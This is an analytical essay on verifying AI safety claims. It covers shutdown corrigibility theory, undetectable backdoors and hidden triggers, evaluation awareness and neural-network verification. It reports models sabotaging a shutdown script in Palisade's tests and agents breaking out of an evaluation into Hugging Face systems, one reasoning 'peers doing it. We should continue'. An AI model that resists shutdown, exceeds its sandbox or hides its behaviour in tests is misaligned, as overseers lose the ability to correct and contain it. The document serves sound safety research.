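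Engineers can check a disposition completely in a small program. Suppose a controller has 1,000 reachable states and reads no other input after a shutdown command. An engineer can put it in each state, send the command and check whether it stops within ten steps. This takes at most 10,000 steps and proves how the controller would respond even to commands nobody will ever give. The state of an agent built on a language model includes all the text it has read, so nobody can list all its states.

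### The parts of claim D

Claim D combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Part | Kind of claim | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes no action more than *k* steps after the command | Safety property | A monitor, or a proof that covers every reachable state |
| It does not act beforehand to prevent the command | Safety property if engineers list the forbidden acts, such as editing the shutdown script. Otherwise a comparison between runs | For the comparison, a model of how its actions change the chance of a command |
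| It does not act beforehand to provoke the command | As above | As above |
| It does not mislead the person who decides | A claim about beliefs, like claim C | A way to determine what the system and the person believe |
| Any successor it creates has all these features | A claim about programs that may not exist yet | A certificate for each successor, or a fixed list of permitted ones |

The third part matters because a system that gained from being off might misbehave until someone shut it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes giving AI systems the goal of shutting down. A system that could reach its own off-button would press it, and one that escaped human control would turn itself off instead of harming people. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this risk is not so serious. Developers who rely on this argument still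 cannot claim that the system has no incentive to provoke the shutdown command.

### Removing the incentive to interfere

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off. In their model, the agent acts once, its programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent then acts again. The agent receives the utility of its normal task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed utility *c* for shutting down if someone does.

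Suppose the agent has three possible first actions:

| First action | Task utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Discourage pressing | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Encourage pressing | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If *c* is below 7.75, the agent does best by discouraging the programmers from pressing the button, and if *c* is above 10.25, by encouraging them to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist whenever an agent can give up some utility to change the chance of a press. Both thresholds get closer to 10 as the utility lost by interfering shrinks. In this example, only *c* = 10 removes both incentives however small that loss is, because it makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

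An indifferent agent also has no reason to look after the button. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain, it may neglect equipment that is useful only for shutdown, or create successors that ignore commands. They describe a later version, *causal indifference*, in which the agent maximises

E[task utility | do(no command)] + E[shutdown utility | do(command)]

Here "do" means that someone sets the command from outside, so nothing the agent did could have influenced it. The agent gains nothing by influencing the command but has to prepare for both cases, which gives it a reason to keep its successors obedient. It still has no reason to keep the human properly informed.

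Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in 2016. An agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruptions. They proved that some learning algorithms, including the widely used Q-learning, can still learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, provided the agent keeps exploring. This result concerns what the agent learns to do and does not imply that it would protect the button.

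The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved more generally that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley suggests dropping one of these conditions, that an agent must either prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. The agent would then have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would not give up anything to make a run longer or shorter. Exact indifference is more fragile than this lack of preference, because in the example a change from 10 to 10.01 gives the agent a slight reason to want the button pressed. No one has yet shown that training can reliably produce such preferences in capable systems.

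Soares and colleagues reject the simpler idea of penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. They argue that the agent would still have reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of "deception" does not cover.

### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once and prevent the human from switching it off, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide.

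Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to a payment being worth +100 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −100. Acting at once is worth 20 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for the human to decide, and the human always decides correctly, only a good payment goes through, so waiting is worth 60 on average. If the human decides wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 60 − 100*q*, so the robot should wait only if *q* is below 0.4.

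Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the payment is good. Acting is worth 98 and waiting is worth 99 − 100*q*, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch if the human makes mistakes more than 1 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff in how uncertain the robot should be. A robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is also necessary when the robot learns the human's preferences from signals and the human is not fully rational.

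The robot's acceptance of shutdown therefore depends on its current beliefs. A test result from its first week may no longer hold a year later, when the robot has learned enough to be confident. The robot may also be confident but wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would study which drugs satisfy people most, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from giving them out.

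### Obedience to commands that nobody gives

Carey and Everitt give a definition that separates a disposition from a clean record. Let *H* = 0 mean that the human gives the shutdown command, and *S* = 0 that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. They distinguish two conditions:

- *Obedience*: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1
- *Obedience on distribution*: P(*S* ≠ 0 and *H* = 0) = 0

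The first condition requires the system to stop if someone sets the command from outside, even in a situation where nobody would have given it. The second requires only that the system never ignore a command it receives. A system that talks everyone out of giving the command meets the second condition automatically.

A system that obeys shutdown commands is not made safer by this if the human never gives one. Carey and Everitt therefore add *vigilance*, meaning that the human gives the command whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, given the information available. They also add *caution*, meaning that shutdown does no harm on average. Without caution, the system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would leave it on.

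A system with all three features provably benefits the human, or at least does no harm, in expectation. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the system to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is assumed to be harmless.

The difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if engineers could write those values down, they could build a system that maximises them and would have much less need for a shutdown command. Their definition also allows some manipulation. For example, a system could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cures cancer, since a vigilant human might still prefer to leave it on. "Shut down" also needs a definition for a system that runs an electricity network, where cutting the power could be dangerous.

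### Giving obedience more weight than the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids this balancing of utilities by giving obedience more weight than any possible gain from the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of scores for five behaviours: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

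Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first item and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 14 points. Waiting loses nothing on the second item, because it never damages the switch. It can lose at most 8 points on truth, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, or 13 in total. An agent that maximises this sum exactly will therefore always wait.

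The proof is sound, but it concerns an agent that receives points for waiting, and a trained system may not behave like that agent. Nayebi allows for some error by proving that, in a single round, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning.

The truth score also leaves a gap, because the agent could mislead the human with a true statement, as Bronston did. Among the true messages that the other scores permit, the agent chooses the one whose effect on the human's decision is best for the task. Nayebi also shows that an obedient agent can do harm if the overseer approves everything.

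When an agent acts over many rounds, the proof applies only if the agent cares little about the future. Let γ be the factor by which a reward shrinks with each round of delay. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best, but the paper's own conditions are stricter. The safety margin for irreversible effects must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total score. That margin is less than α<sub>4</sub>, the weight on the score for irreversible effects, while the total is more than 4α<sub>4</sub>, because three other weights are larger than α<sub>4</sub>. So γ must be below 1/9, which means a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for more patient agents, but clipping the task reward would not help, since the limit holds even if that reward is zero. A better proof might remove the limit.

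Nayebi then considers agents that an attacker has modified. Whether such an agent will ever commit a violation is undecidable in general, but decidable for a fixed number of steps. If the agent and environment use finitely many random bits, a computer could in principle try every combination of them. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and claims that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

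That claim is too strong if taken literally. An agent could misbehave only if the environment's random bits solve a given logic puzzle. The procedure would then quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which most computer scientists believe no fast procedure can do. Sampling can distinguish a zero probability of misbehavior from a probability of one in a thousand, but not from one in 2<sup>64</sup>.

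### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether language models would let a computer shut them down in the middle of a task. The models worked through simple maths problems and received a warning that a shutdown script, which they could edit, would run when they asked for the next problem. In an early version of the test, Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1.

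Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials, even though the prompt explicitly told them not to. The rates depended heavily on the instruction's wording and also on its position. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put the most important instructions.

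Training on difficult tasks may have taught the models to get around obstacles, including the shutdown script. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested instead that the models had received conflicting instructions and put the task first. When they changed the prompt in the early version of the test to say that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Palisade's later results suggest that unclear instructions do not explain every case.

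Under either reading, the first part of claim D is false in these trials, because a system that keeps acting after the command violates it whatever the reason. But the reason matters for predicting what a model will do elsewhere. Since a few words could change the rate so much, the claim "this model accepts shutdown" is too vague to test unless it specifies the instructions, the task and the model's permissions. The figures are for 2025 models and do not carry over to newer ones.

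### What finite tests cannot distinguish

Suppose a model passes every shutdown test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem about what its testers can conclude. It has three assumptions:

1. The testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible models include some that respond to signs of testing.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere.

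Every test result then has the same probability for both models, so no analysis of the results can determine which one the testers have. This conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and illustrative. The theorem shows that repeating the same kind of test cannot rule out that a model which passes will misbehave, but it does not show that such misbehavior is likely.

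In a simulation, agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One agent avoided lava everywhere, and another took dangerous shortcuts when there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs in which guardrails always marked the safe path, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second failed 0.008 percent. When the guardrails were missing half the time, the first agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second failed 48.4 percent.

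Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output "refuse" when its system prompt said it was under evaluation and "comply" when the prompt said it was in use. With the exact prompts from training, it chose the right label for every new request. With paraphrased prompts, it was right in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. It wrote "refuse" 458 times when a paraphrase indicated a test and 501 times when it indicated ordinary use, so it had learned the wording of the prompts rather than their meaning.

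The experiment shows that a short training run can produce a model with two modes, so a test of only one mode would miss the other. It does not show that ordinary training produces such models. Testing this model with both prompts would easily have revealed both modes.

Santos-Grueiro's analysis includes a more encouraging result. Let *I* be the information, in natural units, that a model's inputs give about whether it is in a test, and *V* the total variation distance between its behaviour in tests and in use. If tests and real use are equally common,

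*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

To keep *V* below 0.01, *I* must be at most 0.00005, while an input that always reveals a test has *I* = 0.69. Making tests more realistic improves the evidence, but this bound is useful only when the tests are extremely realistic.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a related limit of behavioural tests. Responding differently to two kinds of input shows that a model can tell them apart, but a model that responds the same way to both may also be able to tell them apart. A shutdown test can therefore expose a model that behaves differently when tested, but finding no difference does not show that the model fails to recognise tests.

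### Hidden triggers and backdoors

A model does not need to recognise a test if its trigger is so rare that no test will include it. Suppose a model ignores the shutdown command only when its input contains a particular 64-bit number. There are 2<sup>64</sup> such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If each test uses a random one, the probability that a billion tests find the trigger is about

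10<sup>9</sup>/2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>

At a billion tests per second, testers would need about 400 years to have an even chance of finding the trigger. The trigger would hardly ever occur by accident, but whoever planted it could use it at any time.

Searching more cleverly may not help either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier for a customer can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its answers, that the customer has no practical way to detect. Their first method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature of the rest, when it gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can use the key to add a signature to any input with only a small change. Anyone without the key would have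 to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes that such forgery is infeasible, an assumption that the security of much internet traffic also relies on.

This method hides the backdoor only from people who query the classifier. Someone who can read the network may notice the part that checks signatures. The second method hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and training data, because the attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. But it works for a special type of network whose first layer is random, and it assumes that a mathematical problem about noisy data is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for large language models.

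"Undetectable" here means that detection would take too much computation. With unlimited time, a customer could try every input. If the backdoor relies on small changes to the input, the customer may also be able to make it useless without finding it, for example by adding noise to the inputs, as in randomised smoothing.

### What access to the weights restores

Auditors who have the weights can replay runs, confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and search for triggers by calculating which input changes would most affect the output. For a small network, a proof that covers every input also covers any trigger. Santos-Grueiro adds that a model's internal activity might distinguish two models that behave identically in tests, but does not claim that today's tools can do this reliably.

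Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested several such tools in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. These tools matter because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The paper cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without prompting only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

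Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave this recognition out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier activations, using ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None was consistently better than chance.

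The sign is an imperfect label, however. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so it may mark exam questions more than tests in general. Some detectors may also have failed because the researchers built them on the original model and the extra training then changed the activations.

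For the first part of claim D, engineers can use an external monitor, as with the five-second rule, instead of such detectors. They can also give real shutdown commands at random moments during ordinary work, so the model has no separate test to recognise. If the model passes these drills, the results would put an upper bound on its likely failure rate under those conditions, but would reveal little about a rare situation in which it had an unusually strong reason to resist.

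## Compare what has been proved with what safety arguments need

Developers deciding whether to train or release an AI system have to argue from the evidence they have that it is safe enough. Proofs about neural networks could supply part of that evidence, and verifiers have become much more powerful since Katz and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks in 2017.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

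An annual competition called VNN-COMP measures this progress. For each problem, a tool must prove that a network has a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five of the 24 sets of problems.

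| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Conditions on the advice within stated ranges | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 (139 proofs) |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region of embeddings | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proofs) |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to one photo | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 (all proofs) |
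| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to one image | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 (no proofs) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to one image | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 (all proofs) |

The ACAS Xu row shows how fast the tools have improved. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished, but three tools now settle every problem in the set, taking at most two minutes on each.

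A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each proof covers only small changes to a single photo. When the changes are small enough, most ReLU units stay on or stay off, which leaves few cases to check separately. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation than ReLU networks.

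The overall 94 percent also depends on which problems people submit. Almost a third of them involve the sentence classifier, and without those the winner's share falls to 91 percent. On a set of 60 problems chosen to include very difficult ones, α,β-CROWN settled 38. These problems involve image classifiers trained in a way that makes proofs easier but reduces their accuracy. One of the networks labels 57 percent of test images correctly, and the verifier can certify a correct and stable label for only 35 percent.

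The sentence classifier is the closest of these to a chatbot safeguard. It has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into embeddings of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box, but other ways of asking the question may fall outside it. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the tools found a point with the wrong label.

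Some problems involve more than a single answer from a network. In one set, each network combines a controller with a model of the machine it controls, and the tool has to show that the machine stays within its limits from every state in a bounded space. That is a proof by invariant, like the one for the expenses program. The winner settled all 12 problems in this set, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the machines have only two to six state variables. A new file format also lets a property refer to several copies of a network, which is needed to compare runs. In 50 problems about whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, the best tools found a counterexample every time.

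Users can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust the tool when it reports a proof. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, lost points for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would turn the tools' results into certificates.

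### Transformers and compact proofs

Language models are transformers, so the last row of the first table matters most for them. The two vision transformers in that row have two or three layers and label about 60 percent of small images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but that result is doubtful. The people who set the problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also lost points for ten results on other problems.

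The winner did better on a set of image generators, some of them transformers, settling 20 of 21 problems. Those networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. A prompt of a few hundred words can vary in far more ways. Llama 3.3 70B also has about 900,000 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. The best guarantees for such models are still bounds like BEAVER's, which cover short answers to one prompt at a time.

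Researchers have also tried to make proofs easier by first working out how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies transformers with a single attention layer that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible lists would give its exact accuracy. If researchers find that the network gives more attention to larger numbers, they can instead calculate, for each pair of a largest number and a smaller one, how far the smaller one can push the network toward a wrong answer. That takes about 2,000 calculations, and the worst pairs give a lower limit on the accuracy for all 17 million lists.

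*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form. A verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Better explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so the method also tests whether an explanation is right.

The main obstacle is that a trained network contains many small, patternless errors that the explanation leaves out. A worst-case proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer the wrong way. Gross and colleagues found that these errors compound, and they suggest accepting estimates for typical cases instead of worst-case proofs. The networks they studied also lack parts that ordinary language models have. Even a successful proof of this kind only bounds average accuracy on a stated distribution, so it allows some failures and does not show where they occur.

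*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests relating types of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. This could show which tasks a given design can and cannot perform, but much more would be needed to show how a particular trained model will behave.

### The claims in a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power argue that their systems are safe in a document called a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can contain proofs, but it also has to explain why its claims together support the conclusion. The debate about how to write one for advanced AI is still new, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

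The simplest argument is that the system is unable to cause the harm, but this fails once a model becomes capable enough. In sketches of safety cases from 2024, Anthropic imagines a model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. They also cannot rule out that it could deliberately do badly in tests or undermine monitoring. They therefore have to argue that the model is contained, that monitoring would catch it, or that it has no harmful intent. Arguing that it has no harmful intent includes showing that it does not *scheme*, which Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) defines as hiding its true capabilities and objectives and covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

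*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the better argument. Its developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which no other strategy would earn the system much more.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
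3. The error rate does not drift above a limit ε while the system is in use and still learning.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, which is an assumption about the environment.

The table lists ten claims of these kinds. Its last column gives the strongest kind of evidence current methods could supply, whether or not any company has published it.

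| Claim | What it is about | Inputs and times | Are runs compared? | Terms to define | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | The model and its users | All users, prompts and tools, while anyone has access | Yes, with and without the model | "Help", "novice" | Judgement, informed by trials |
| Agents in a test cannot affect outside computers | The test environment | Every action until the test ends | No | "Outside" | Proof under assumptions |
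| An agent uses only approved tools | The software around the model | Every action | No | None, given a list | Proof under assumptions |
| A flagged process stops within 30 minutes unless someone shows that the alert was false | The control software | Every alert | No | What counts as showing it | Proof under assumptions |
| The monitor catches harmful actions | The monitor and the model | Every action, including attempts at evasion | No | "Harmful" | Statistical bound for the attacks tested |
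| The model does not hide its abilities in tests | The model | Every test of ability | Yes, with its best effort | "Best effort" | Judgement |
| The model does not scheme | The model's dispositions | Every situation, including unobserved ones | Yes, observed and unobserved | "Goal", "covertly" | Judgement |
| Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium | The training process | Every strategy the system could learn | Yes, with other strategies | "Approximate" | Judgement |
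| The error rate stays below ε | The system and its tasks | All tasks while it is in use | Yes, as an average | "Error" | Statistical bound while tasks stay similar |
| At that rate, no unacceptable outcome occurs | The system and the world | The whole period of use | No | "Unacceptable" | Judgement |

None of the ten claims can be proved unconditionally, because each concerns a system operating in the world. The three that can be proved under assumptions are about ordinary software, as in the containment verification of PocketFlow. The claims about the model itself rest on judgement, even though VNN-COMP is entirely about proving how neural networks behave. Those proofs cover stated conditions on inputs and outputs, whereas a safety case must cover what a model is disposed to do in situations that nobody has listed.

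The last row shows why a low error rate may not be enough. Suppose a system checks each new software release three times, and an unsafe release goes out only if it passes all three checks. Testers have shown that each check wrongly passes at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe releases. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe release goes out is at most (10<sup>−4</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>−12</sup>. But if the system makes all three errors on the same 1 in 10,000 unsafe releases, the error rate per check is the same and the chance is 10<sup>−4</sup>, a hundred million times higher.

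Shared blind spots could produce this pattern, and so could a system that chose when to fail. The developers therefore have to show that errors do not cluster where they do most harm. Showing this partly depends on the claim that the model does not scheme, so a statistical bound in one row of the table can rely on a judgement in another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a supposedly isolated evaluation of the agents' hacking skills.

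The containment claim, in the second row of the table, failed most plainly. Containment is a safety property in the formal sense, since one unauthorised connection to an outside computer refutes it, and nobody has to know what an agent wanted or believed. Moon and Varshney would call it boundary-enforceable. The engineers' false assumption was of the kind that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that every outside effect passes through a channel the engineers control. A proof about the test environment would have helped only if its model had included the route the agents took.

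The break-in is therefore poor evidence that AI safety depends on properties nobody can verify. Containment is among the easiest properties to state and enforce, although it is harder to enforce during a test of hacking skills.

The claim that the agents would keep to what people intended also failed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which called the event a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that attacking external infrastructure was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This makes the violation unusually clear, because investigators would otherwise have had to infer from the break-in alone whether the agent understood the limits of its task. Großmann argues that a bad outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment,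 because people can always decide afterwards that they never intended it. The intended limits therefore have to be on record beforehand.

A monitor could also have easily flagged that sentence. The agents still broke in, so either no monitor checked such text or nothing acted on it in time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports tighter limits on network access and permissions, and a rule that a flagged process halts unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An auditor can check dated logs to see whether OpenAI followed this rule, which is one part of "effective monitoring". The rule covers only processes that the monitor flags, and an agent can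 do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

The alignment part is much less definite. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this type while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". An auditor could check whether a network connection was closed, but this phrase sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

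### Whether more effort would close the gap

Verification may fall short of what safety arguments need because it is young, and it may catch up. The ACAS Xu results support this view, as does the tool that came second in the competition. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak, who had earlier found the ACAS Xu collisions with Tran, built that tool in two months by having AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. If AI systems can write verifiers this well, the labour of building and improving them may soon stop being the main constraint.

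More effort would help most with the claims about software and with small networks that act as filters or controllers. It could also extend proofs to larger transformers, though theory gives some reason for caution. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of an idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But this result describes the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks became easy to verify even though verifying ReLU networks is also hard in the worst case.

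Competitors now verify bigger networks in less time, but they still prove largely the same sorts of numerical condition. Safety arguments also need definitions of terms such as "scheme" and "unacceptable", which a faster verifier cannot provide.

Großmann concludes the opposite, that verifying a property of a model cannot settle whether AI is safe. The argument is that alignment with human values has no stable definition, that nobody could guarantee it in open-ended use even with a definition, and that guaranteeing it would not make society safe.

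The argument about definitions is convincing against broad claims. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Whether the help was acceptable depends on a fact nobody knew at the time, so no check could have settled the question then. The argument is much weaker against narrow claims. Großmann accepts that developers can specify some targets explicitly, such as a list of approved actions, and the containment claim does not mention values.

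Großmann's argument about guarantees relies partly on undecidability and worst-case complexity, which limit only general procedures. Großmann accepts this but considers the worst case the right standard for a general guarantee. A safety case doesn't need a general guarantee, because it concerns one system in one context. Großmann's stronger point is that rare failures add up when people use a system very often, and that one failure can spread to many other systems if the system can copy itself.

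The most important part of the argument is that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that a group of well-behaved systems may not behave well together. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical principles. Another example is software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends even more police, although each decision follows correctly from the data.

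Suppose a company runs ten purchasing assistants, and a proof shows that each spends at most 100 euros a day. If the department's budget is 500 euros a day, the assistants can overspend it by 500 even though each meets its specification. The company can fix this by having all ten draw on one shared account and proving a 500-euro daily limit for that account. Assume-guarantee reasoning similarly requires engineers to state what each part needs from the others. Guarantees can therefore compose when people design them to. This is much harder for effects on opinion, crime or employment, where nobody can enforce a shared limit or list all the parts.

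The two readings therefore apply to different rows of the table. For containment, approved tools and deadlines, closing the gap mostly takes more effort, as the Hugging Face case suggests. Scheming and unacceptable outcomes first need a better claim for a verifier to check. The error rate is an intermediate case, because sampling can bound it only while the tasks stay similar and people agree on what counts as an error.

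Großmann wants society to put more resources into watching the effects of AI and responding quickly, for example if AI agents start to flood public offices with applications. That approach also depends on claims that could be false, but many of them are easy to check. For example, an office could require a developer to suspend an agent within an hour of a complaint, and the times of the complaint and the suspension would show whether the developer had complied.
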